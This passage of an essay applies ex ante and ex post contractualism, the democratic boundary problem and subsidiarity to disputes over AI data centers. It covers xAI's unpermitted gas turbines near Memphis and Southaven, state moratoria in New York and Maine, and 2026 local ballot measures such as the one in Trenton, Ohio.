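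Johann Frick argued in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) for judging risks beforehand, or *ex ante*. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyzes one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine, as anyone thinking only of one child's interests would, even though about 1,000 children will die. He would reject a vaccine certain to fail 1,000 children whose names the doctors already knew, since those children would have no chance of benefiting from it.

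On Frick's view, the town plant is far preferable, because a townsperson's objection is only a thousandth as strong as a street resident's. If we judge *ex post*, after the harm, the two plants tie, because a person who dies has the same objection wherever she lived, and the chance of at least one death in a given year is about 4.9% for both.

The *ex post* view may even forbid both plants. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm as foreseeable once each of *n* people faces roughly a 1-in-*n* chance of it, and both plants reach that level of risk after twenty years. Without exceptions, the same reasoning would ban air travel, because a part falling from an airplane will eventually injure someone on the ground. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice as a dilemma, since judging by outcomes rules out most public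 policy, while judging by prospects may differ little from cost-benefit analysis.

Rüger also objects that Frick's view depends on whether we know who is in danger. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 townspeople have an undiagnosed lung condition, and the town plant's exhaust gives each of them a one-in-a-thousand chance of death while harming no one else. As far as anyone knows, each townsperson's risk is still one in a million, so the town plant is preferable on Frick's view. If doctors then identify the 50, the town plant becomes no better than the street plant on his view, although the same people face the same danger. Rüger makes the point with hostages in glass boxes, only one of which a bullet can pierce, and argues that making the boxes opaque should not change whom we protect.

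This matters for real pollution, which mainly harms infants, the elderly and people with asthma or heart disease. A company might seem to gain a moral advantage by not finding out who these people are. Frick partly answers this objection by excusing ignorance only when learning more would be an unjustifiable burden. A polluter could not plead ignorance if a routine study would have shown who was in danger.

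Endörfer is concerned with what happens to the victims. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to a falling airplane part. If Jeb's claim depends only on the risk he faced beforehand, he is owed compensation for a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, which is almost nothing. Endörfer argues that the *ex post* view can require compensation for the injury itself, and that if it does, it does not have to forbid air travel.

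### How much more risk people accept by choice

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. His article in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking, driving, flying and using electric power. He compared these death rates with each activity's benefit, measured as what people spent on a voluntary activity or what an involuntary one added to their income. Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. He concluded that for the same benefit, people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.

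Later research cast doubt on the figure of 1,000. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his methods. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Eugene, Oregon, about the risks of thirty activities and technologies. Respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people had accepted them. They tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar ones and ones they felt they could control. Choice therefore seems to affect how much risk people will tolerate, but no one has a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

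Starr's method would also imply that people in a polluted neighborhood find the pollution acceptable, even if they merely put up with it.

### Environmental justice in southwest Memphis

Environmental justice is the demand that pollution not fall more heavily on poor people and racial minorities, and that those who live with it have a fair say in decisions about it. The movement became nationally known in 1982, when residents of Warren County, North Carolina, which had a large Black population, protested a landfill for toxic soil. A 1987 study by the United Church of Christ found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste sites better than income did. Skeptics replied that poor and minority families might have moved in after the sites were built because housing nearby was cheap. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha tested this in 2015 by following neighborhoods over time, and found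 that companies had mostly chosen places where such families already lived.

In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that freed slaves founded after the Civil War. A 2013 study put the cancer risk from air pollution in southwest Memphis at about four times the national average. In 2020 a representative of an oil pipeline company called its planned route through the area "the point of least resistance". Residents opposed the pipeline, and the company dropped the project the next year.

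The grid could not supply Colossus quickly enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines. By the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local groups, had counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, none with an air permit. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW and capped their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at 87 tons a year.

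xAI then built a larger power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, a suburb of about 55,000 people. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. According to the complaint, there were at least 27 by April, with a capacity of at least 495 MW, and they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In November, Loynds (2026), in *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem*,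 reported that xAI had more generators near Memphis than it had disclosed, mostly on the Mississippi side.

There is less evidence about what residents have breathed. A contractor for the city of Memphis sampled the air on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for, but it did not test for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for *Time* and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels right around the Memphis site had risen 79% since xAI arrived. Neither result supports a reliable estimate of deaths like the 0.05 a year in the example, because two days of sampling are weak evidence of exposure over a year, and a rise in peak levels does not show how much average levels rose or how many people became ill.

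The federal government has sided with xAI. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, according to *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* (Moon, 2026). By September, it was asking the judge to let it join the case or else pause the case, and it called the data center critical to military efforts, according to *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026). On October 19, the court refused a government bid to end the case. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department has the power to end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

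On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents in a separate proposed class action say noise from the power plant has lowered their home values.

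### What xAI owed its neighbors

A cost-benefit analyst should ask whether running the Colossus 2 turbines without the usual controls was worth the extra pollution, rather than compare the harm from the exhaust with the data center's total value, because xAI could have run cleaner turbines. If the NAACP's figure is right, the Southaven turbines could emit about 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt, roughly ten times the 0.35 tons the Memphis permit allows. The main benefit was speed, since permits and pollution controls take time. If that speed was worth a great deal to xAI, then on Nozick's view the company can afford to pay the people who breathe the exhaust.

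By Hansson's standard, the case against xAI is stronger in southwest Memphis than in Southaven. Memphis has set aside a quarter of the city property tax it collects from xAI for neighborhoods within five miles of the data center, so residents do benefit. But they already lived with far more industrial pollution than most people who use xAI's products, and a system that keeps adding risks to the same neighborhood, even small ones, is hard to call equitable.

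Frick's view depends on the risk to the most exposed person, perhaps a child with asthma who lives downwind, and no one has published a good estimate of that risk. The permit process exists partly to produce such estimates before a plant runs, when officials can still require changes. Skipping the process would therefore wrong the neighbors even if the turbines did little damage. xAI can reasonably say that it relied on the regulator, and Judge Brown agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position. That shifts some of the blame to Mississippi officials, although the residents were still exposed.

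The NAACP is asking the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Controls would reduce the risk for everyone nearby, including people who could never prove that the exhaust harmed them. The penalties would mostly go to the US Treasury, so residents who want compensation will need a case like the one over noise.

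## Who is affected, and which level of government should decide

xAI's turbines in Southaven stand just south of the Tennessee line, so a south wind carries their exhaust toward Memphis. Mississippi officials decided whether the turbines needed permits, and nobody in Memphis votes for those officials. Philosophers call the question of who should take part in which decisions the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant that Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament. The Danes had hardly any influence over it, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

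### Affected by a decision or bound by it

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to the people a law binds. For example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen, but it also affects foreign crews who fish for the same stock. Similarly, a county's zoning decision binds people who own or use land in the county, but not a family just over the county line, even if they can hear a data center's fans.

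The all-subjected principle gives a fairly clear electorate, close to the one that already exists. It also has a good rationale, since a government that punishes people for disobeying a law owes them a part in making it. But Arrhenius points out that anyone who traveled to South Africa and broke its laws could be prosecuted there, so in one sense those laws bind everybody. Defenders of the principle can limit it to people who live under the law now, but then people in Memphis get no say over decisions made in Southaven.

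Critics of the all-affected principle say that it gives too many people power over too much. Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all four, yet nobody thinks all five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that a say does not have to be a vote. In his view, the woman should have a veto, and the suitors may plead their case. This saves the principle, but someone still has to decide which effects count and what kind of say each should give the people affected.

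### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

If people disagree about whether a county or the whole surrounding region should vote on a data center, they could hold a preliminary vote on that question. But they would first have to agree on who could take part, and a vote to settle that would raise the same problem again. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) concluded that no group can choose its electorate democratically, because a democratic choice already requires an electorate.

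Goodin also argued that the all-affected principle is circular. People downwind of a proposed data center will breathe its exhaust if the county approves it, but if the county refuses, their air stays the same and the decision seems not to have affected them. Nobody could therefore know whether they were entitled to vote until the vote was over. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, he accepted that this would ideally give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He knew that was impossible, and suggested international rules under which outsiders could at least claim compensation.

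Arrhenius avoids the circle by counting people as affected if one available outcome would be better for them than another, so the people downwind have a stake whichever side wins. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, answer the regress by imagining a monarch who sets fair voting rules just before handing power to the people. Nobody voted on those rules, but the decisions people later make under them are still democratic.

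Both replies seem right. A county can decide democratically about a data center even though its residents never voted on the county's borders. But whether the county is the right group to decide depends on who gains and who loses.

### One campus in five rings

A hypothetical 250 MW campus sits at the edge of a county, and the figures for its effects are made up. Its 300 closest neighbors hear the fans and breathe the generator exhaust. The harm to each of them is equivalent to losing $5,000 a year, even after counting their share of the tax revenue. The county's other 40,000 residents share $25 million a year in property tax from the campus, or $625 each.

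Beyond them are 5 million households on the same grid. The campus might add $10 a year to each household's bills if the grid is short of supply, or save each household about as much if the grid has spare capacity. The fourth ring is people downwind of the generators and of the power plants that supply the campus, some of whom may live in another state. Each faces a small added health risk.

The last group affected is AI users elsewhere. Under Arrhenius's test, their stake depends on how much this decision affects them, even though they may value AI a great deal. If the developer would otherwise build in another county, blocking the project here would harm these users only through delay or extra cost.

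| Group | What they stand to gain or lose | Say under the all-affected principle | Say in the county's decision under the all-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Noise, exhaust, perhaps lower home values | The most per person | One vote each if they live in the county |
| Rest of the county | Tax revenue and some jobs | Moderate | One vote each |
| Households on the grid | Slightly higher or lower bills | Little each, but a lot in total | None, though they have a say in their own state's rules on rates |
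| People downwind | Slightly more pollution | Little for most, more for the sick | None if they live outside the county |
| AI users elsewhere | Slightly earlier or cheaper services | Very little | None |

Some philosophers hold that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it, but this rule would not protect the neighbors. Leaving aside the outer two rings, whose stakes are hard to price, the neighbors have $1.5 million a year at stake, the rest of the county $25 million and the grid's households $50 million. Votes weighted by these stakes would give the neighbors 2% of the total. The campus would lose by 51.5 to 25 if bills rise and win by 75 to 1.5 if they fall, and the neighbors' votes would not change either result.

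When everyone votes for their own interests, weighting votes by stake gives the same answer as a cost-benefit analysis. Both methods ignore how much harm falls on any one person. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, warns that people asked to report their own stakes would exaggerate them to get more votes.

Goodin defends equal votes in a general-purpose government because it decides many things, so residents' stakes roughly even out over the years. A resident with little at stake in a school may have a lot at stake in a road. Stakes do not even out this way in a body that decides only one kind of thing, such as a water board. By this reasoning, equal votes are easier to justify in a county board election than in a referendum on one data center campus.

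A better way to apply the all-affected principle is to give each group a say over the effect that reaches it. The neighbors could have a noise limit that no majority may waive, while the grid's households have a say over who pays for new power lines. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would put less weight on who decides and more on what anyone may do to other people. At least for the neighbors, a limit they can enforce is better protection than 300 votes out of 40,300.

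### NIMBYs and holdouts

NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard". Strictly, a NIMBY is someone who wants a thing to exist, but near other people instead. Officials and developers often use the word loosely for anyone who opposes a project near their home.

The serious argument behind the label is that towns deciding separately can all refuse a facility that would benefit them as a group. Suppose a facility would bring each of ten towns $2 million a year, whichever town hosted it, but would do $5 million a year of harm to the host. The host would lose $3 million a year overall, so each town has good reason to refuse. But if all ten refuse, they give up a combined gain of $15 million a year. The other nine could compensate the host, but each would prefer that the other eight paid.

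A holdout has a different kind of power. If a railroad needs a strip of land from each of 100 farmers, the last farmer to sell can demand most of the railroad's profit, because the other 99 strips are useless without the last one. Governments often respond to holdouts with eminent domain, the power to take land for public use in return for compensation.

Data centers fit the holdout problem badly, because a developer needs one good site, not every site along a route. Much of their work can be done far from users. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so moving a data center 500 kilometers farther away adds about five milliseconds to a round trip, which someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice. Training a model involves no waiting user. Some services need to be close to their customers, and large supplies of power are scarce, so a few sites are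 hard to replace. But when a town refuses a data center, the developer usually moves the project somewhere else.

The ten-town problem fits better, though so far only in part. There are about a hundred local moratoria, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. The moratoria matter more if they cover the places with spare power, and refusals could eventually become common enough to slow construction nationally. A single town's refusal may also help some people less than they expect. If a campus moves to another county on the same grid, the neighbors escape the noise, but households across the region still pay for the power it needs.

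Research on other unwanted facilities suggests caution about the NIMBY label. In "Wind Power and the NIMBY-Myth" (2000), the Dutch researcher Maarten Wolsink argued that strict NIMBY motives explain less of the opposition to wind farms than people's views of the landscape and the way authorities make decisions. Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett (2005) examined why British wind farms often failed to get permission although most of the public supported wind power. They suggested that self-interest may be one reason, but also that many people support wind power only on certain conditions and that a determined minority can dominate local planning. Patrick Devine-Wright (2009) proposed that opponents are often protecting a place they are attached to.

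NIMBYs do exist, however. Michael Hankinson (2018) found that renters in expensive American cities tended to support new housing for the city as a whole but oppose it in their own neighborhoods. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup they did not want a data center nearby, but that result does not distinguish NIMBYs from people who oppose data centers anywhere. A complaint can also be true even if the motive is selfish. Someone who uses a chatbot can still be right that a data center's fans are too loud.

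### Subsidiarity

If towns may overlook how their choices affect others, one response is to move the decision to a higher level of government, as American housing policy has done. Reason's *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers* (2026), by Christian Britschgi, explains that housing advocates turned to state governments because towns have stronger incentives to oppose new homes, and that state laws limiting local refusals have had some success.

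Subsidiarity is the rule that the lowest level of government capable of handling a matter should decide it. A higher level steps in only when the matter crosses local boundaries or the lower level cannot or will not deal with it properly. The European Union has adopted the rule, and Goodin notes that most countries follow something like it. It fits the all-affected principle because it is meant to give each matter to the smallest government that covers most of the people affected.

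Under subsidiarity, the level of government that should decide on the 250 MW campus depends on the effect. A town or county can limit noise, building height and truck traffic. A state or group of states should decide on water use and exhaust, because an aquifer may lie under several counties and exhaust drifts across all of them. The cost of new power plants is spread across a whole grid, and one county cannot control it by refusing a campus, because a neighboring county may accept it.

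Dividing authority among levels of government is difficult because someone has to decide whether to build the campus as a whole. If every level must approve its own part, any level can stop the project and none can guarantee it. American permitting already works roughly like this. People who want more data centers complain that it creates too many vetoes, and some states have responded by taking away the local one. Subsidiarity supports removing the local veto only if the town cannot handle the decision or its refusal harms outsiders. It doesn't support moving a decision to a higher government just because that government is more likely to give the desired answer. That strategy would also be unreliable. Britschgi observes that with data centers, unlike housing, many states have joined their towns in restricting construction.

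### When a state says no for everyone

A state also overrides towns when it bans data centers that they want. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Hochul signed an order pausing certain state permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year, while officials study their effects and write new standards. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the pause does not cover local permits, or state permit applications that officials had already judged complete. A town can therefore still approve a large data center, but the developer cannot build it yet if the project needs a new state environmental permit.

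The order affects towns differently. Beam (2026) reported in *'An important first step'* that residents of Portland, in the west of the state, were relieved, because a developer had been considering a former golf course there. Hochul discussed the pause with local leaders in the town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, while a $2 billion proposal was pending there, according to WKBW's *Hochul highlights data center moratorium amid proposal to bring $2B facility* (2026). If Tonawanda wants the project, the state may delay it for reasons that have little to do with the town.

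Some of those reasons are good grounds for state action. DLA Piper reports that data centers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW to New York's grid by May 2026, the equivalent of 48 campuses of 250 MW each. Developers will not build all of them, but no town board can judge their combined effect on the grid or decide who should pay for it. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that Hochul also said progress should not arrive with noise pollution. Noise is a weaker reason for a statewide pause, because a town can set its own limit. The state could instead set a minimum noise standard and let towns adopt stricter ones.

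In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of 20 MW or more, a broader measure than Governor Hochul's own pause. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Hochul had not signed the bill by September, when about 200 people rallied to urge her to do so (*Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). President Trump had demanded that she reverse even her narrower pause, and she refused (Stan, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*, 2026).

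Maine offers a clearer case of a town that wanted a data center. A state bill would have stopped state and local governments from approving data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027. The town of Jay had lost its paper mill in 2023, and with it about 22% of its tax base. It then spent two years working on a $550 million data center for the mill site, according to the governor's office in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The project was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to the governor in support. Lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process aimed at projects in Jay and in Sanford, another Maine town, News From The States reported. The final bill had none, so Governor Mills vetoed it, and the legislature sustained the veto.

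Jay had a better claim to have chosen its project than most host communities, although the support came in letters from officials rather than a vote of residents. Whether that was enough depends on the reason for the ban. If the campus would raise electricity bills across Maine, Jay could not accept that cost for the rest of the state. Mills said the developers would avoid harm to ratepayers by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. If she was right, the statewide objection did not apply to Jay, and subsidiarity favors leaving the choice to the town.

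A state needs a stronger reason to force a data center on a town than to delay one the town has accepted. A town can waive only its own claims, and a project's pollution and costs may reach people who never agreed to them. Blocking the project can protect those people, whereas forcing a project on a town burdens residents who refused it. A delay can still do lasting damage if the developer leaves and nobody else wants the site.

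### The charge that local control favors developers

In 2026 both major candidates for governor of Wisconsin endorsed local control of data centers. The Democrat, David Crowley, said that communities should be "the end all be all" on the subject. Salon's opinion article *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* argues that this language hides who would decide. The decision usually falls to a council or zoning board that is short of money and badly outmatched by the companies it faces, rather than to the town meeting voters may imagine. Salon says federal aid fell from roughly 15–25% of municipal revenue in the late 1970s to 3% by the 2000s, which makes a large new taxpayer hard to turn away. *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, a petition for the New York bill, likewise objects that rural planning boards are made up of volunteers who cannot stand up to billion-dollar companies.

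Salon lists councils that approved projects over loud opposition. Marietta, Georgia, voted 5–2 for a data center despite its own six-month moratorium, because the developer had applied before the moratorium began. The council in Edgerton, Kansas, overruled its planning commission. In Fort Worth, Texas, the mayor and eight council members had accepted a total of $46,000 in campaign contributions from the chief executive of a company whose data center they then helped advance. That is about $5,100 per politician, which is reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the money changed a vote. Fort Worth is also one of the largest cities in the country, so a weak local government is not the obvious explanation. These cases show that local officials don't always side with the people who attend their meetings, but Salon selected them to support an argument.

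Local governments often refuse, as they did in most of the cancellations Relae counted. But a developer who can move needs only one acceptance, so towns that have real power over their own land collectively have very little power over whether the campus gets built. Suppose that each of ten suitable towns has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the developer has about an 89% chance of finding a host.

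That is a good result if the town that accepts is like Jay, with an empty industrial site and two years of preparation. But it may instead be the town with the least money, or the one whose officials least understood the contract, and then local control is a poor way to place the project. The developer has no particular reason to prefer a town like Jay.

A state can make the second case less likely without taking the decision away from towns. It can set limits on noise and pollution that towns can't weaken, so a desperate town can't trade away as much protection. It can also lend small towns engineers and lawyers. Hochul's order takes a modest step in this direction by directing the state's development agency to write a framework that helps localities negotiate with developers.

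## Deciding by local vote

A town with the power to refuse a data center can leave the decision to its council or put it to a public vote. Votes became common in 2026. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states that year. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and favored tighter limits in 46.

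### What a ballot measure can do

Local governments make most of their rules as ordinances, which a later council can repeal. In many states, residents who collect enough signatures can propose an ordinance (an initiative) or force a public vote on one the council has just passed (a referendum). A council can also put a question on the ballot without a petition.

A referendum petition can change local rules before anyone votes. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's new data center rules were too weak petitioned against them. The petition would have suspended the rules for about five months. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the council repealed the rules instead, and the mayor pointed out that it could then pass new ones at its next meeting.

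A charter amendment is harder to undo than an ordinance, because the charter is the city's constitution and changing it normally takes another public vote. Voters can also write a ban into a city's land-use plan. Monterey Park, California, did this in June with more than 86% of the vote, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. One supporter told Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that future councils could not overturn the ban even if developers paid to elect friendlier members. The state can still preempt such a ban, or a court can strike it down.

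Some measures require voter approval for later projects rather than banning them. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs a public vote if it would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for any large "tax incremental district", an arrangement that spends the extra property tax from new development on the roads and pipes that serve it. Rejecting a district denies a project this subsidy but does not prohibit its construction.

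*Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) collects reports from Illinois, where voters in four townships around Granite City opposed future data centers by large margins. The votes were advisory, so they did not ban any data centers, but officials may still hesitate to approve a project after such a result.

Residents cannot put every decision on the ballot. Courts commonly let voters decide legislation, which sets general rules, but not administrative acts, which apply those rules to specific cases. Box Elder County used this distinction to refuse a referendum on the Stratos project. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. Petitions can also fail for procedural reasons. The clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected one with about 2,800 signatures because it lacked legal descriptions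 of the land.

### The results of November 3

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. They approved 27 measures: five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoria and seven others, such as voter-approval rules and advisory questions. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed projects, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, the site of a proposed $6 billion data center. Nine of the 40 were advisory.

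Opponents of data centers needed a yes vote in 27 places and a no vote in 13, so people's tendency to vote no when they are unsure about a ballot question cannot explain these results. The margins were also wide. About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a limit on data center size, and in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% told the city council not to approve AI data centers. In Bloomington, Illinois, 77.5% wanted a moratorium.

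Most of these questions reached the ballot because somebody was already fighting a project, and towns that are content with one have little reason to hold a vote, so the score of 40 out of 41 does not mean that nearly every American town would refuse a data center. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped draft many of them. Still, opposition in Ohio extended beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

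The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected a charter amendment by 325 to 105. The amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Several headlines overstated the result by calling it a vote for data centers. The mayor opposed the amendment but denied that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. The amendment's supporters blamed its defeat on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

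Turnout in Harwood was high, with 430 votes cast in a town whose population, including children, is a little over twice that. Local elections often draw far fewer people when no national race is on the ballot. In Trenton, 1,277 of 8,197 registered voters, about 16%, voted in November 2025. A ban passed with turnout that low would be weaker evidence of what the whole town wanted.

### Whether the issue changed party voting

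Many people who voted against data centers seem to have chosen candidates much as they had before. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concluded that the issue probably flipped few votes. One of Heatmap's examples, described by Heath in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (2026), is Conneaut, Ohio, where about two-thirds of voters backed limits but split between the two candidates for governor. In Boulder City, Nevada, about 71% of voters rejected data centers on city land, and the Republican governor did slightly better there than in 2022.

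In NBC's exit poll, 56% of respondents said data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate for Congress. But DCD's *NBC exit poll* notes that these voters leaned heavily Democratic, and many would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway. The Associated Press found that data centers motivated voters less than the cost of living did. David Damore, a political scientist in Las Vegas, told Heath that he had seen no evidence that the issue raised turnout.

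The effect may be larger in local races and close to the sites. MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026) reports defeats in places with controversial proposals, and two of the Box Elder commissioners had already lost their primaries. Similarly, the political scientist Leah Stokes showed in 2016 that Ontario's governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote within about three kilometers of wind turbines. A reaction that local might not show up in citywide totals.

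### What polls add

In a March 2026 survey, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 American adults whether they would favor or oppose building a data center in their area to support AI. Overall, 71% were opposed, 48% strongly and 23% somewhat. Opposition was 75% among Democrats, 74% among independents and 63% among Republicans, and it varied little with income.

Other polls found less opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition was 49% in a survey that ended in March and 61% by July. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives the most recent figure, from late November. The gap between Gallup's 71% and Annenberg's 49% in the same month is too large to be chance and probably comes from how the pollsters asked. Gallup's question mentioned AI, and only 3% of people gave no answer. Surveys that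 make it easier to give no opinion tend to find fewer opponents and fewer supporters. For example, the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 11% would support an AI data center in their community, compared with 27% in Gallup's survey. The rise in Annenberg's figure is better evidence of a trend than any comparison between pollsters.

Most of the local votes with published margins were more lopsided than the national polls. Poll respondents are a cross-section of the country answering questions about a hypothetical project, while local voters are the residents who turn out, often after months of campaigning over a real one.

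Voters have both economic and environmental concerns about data centers. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 67% cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the prospect that corporations would take most of the gains from AI. About half were concerned about local environmental effects. When Gallup asked opponents for their main concern, half named the use of resources such as water and electricity. Others mentioned quality of life, pollution or a dislike of AI itself.

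These answers don't show which reason would change someone's vote, because a person who already dislikes a project can agree with every complaint on a list. Experiments can test this better by describing the same project to different people but changing, for example, its effect on bills. In *Cheap and Clean* (2014), Stephen Ansolabehere and David Konisky used surveys and experiments to study attitudes toward power plants and found that perceived environmental harm mattered more to people than perceived cost. If data centers are similar, a developer who guarantees stable bills may win over fewer voters than the 67% figure suggests.

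### Trenton's vote and the lawsuit over it

In 2025 Trenton, a small city in southwestern Ohio, changed its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district. The real estate company Prologis planned a 250 MW data center there. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) describes what happened next, partly from the company's account. The city began approving plans in September 2025 and issued a zoning certificate in December. On April 29, 2026, a nearby resident appealed the site plan's approval. The city kept issuing permits while the appeal was pending, and the appeal failed in June.

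Residents of Trenton, Ohio, had to go to court to get a vote on a data center ban. According to Direct Message News' *The Ohio Supreme Court just ordered Trenton to put a citizen data center ban…* (2026), the dispute was over the word "electors" in the city charter. The council took it to mean all 8,197 registered voters, so a petition would have needed 820 signatures. The court unanimously held that it meant the 1,277 people who had voted the previous November, which lowered the requirement to 128. Because that is fewer than 2% of registered voters, the petition itself was weak evidence of public opinion.

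The election was much stronger evidence. On November 3, about 80% of voters approved Issue 17, a charter amendment that prohibits data centers that demand more than 25 MW of power, a tenth of what Prologis had planned. The result also blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). However, the vote may have come too late to stop Prologis's project.

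Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12. It argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and that, in any case, the company has a vested right to finish because it received valid permits and spent more than $42 million relying on them. Ohio precedent supports the company. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a city could not refuse a building permit by changing its zoning after the owner had applied under the old rules. The argument is also about fairness, since a company that followed the rules should not lose its investment because they changed later. A city that could cancel permits whenever opinion shifted would also have trouble getting anything built.

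Three days before the suit, attorneys for residents had demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. On November 19 residents asked to join the case. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*, quotes their argument that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal". The city says it will defend the lawsuit, but the residents have good reason to worry. Trenton approved the project and fought over the petition. If it settles or defends the amendment halfheartedly, then without the residents nobody in the case would argue for the side that won 80% of the vote.

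Opponents could also argue that part of the $42 million was a risk the company chose to take. A developer that keeps building during an appeal or a petition drive knows its approval may not last. Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* that Prologis was still building after the election. Fairness depends partly on how much of the money the company spent before the opposition became serious, even if Ohio law protects all of it. The sum is a small part of the cost of a 250 MW campus, but if Trenton had to repay it, the bill would be about $5,100 per registered voter.

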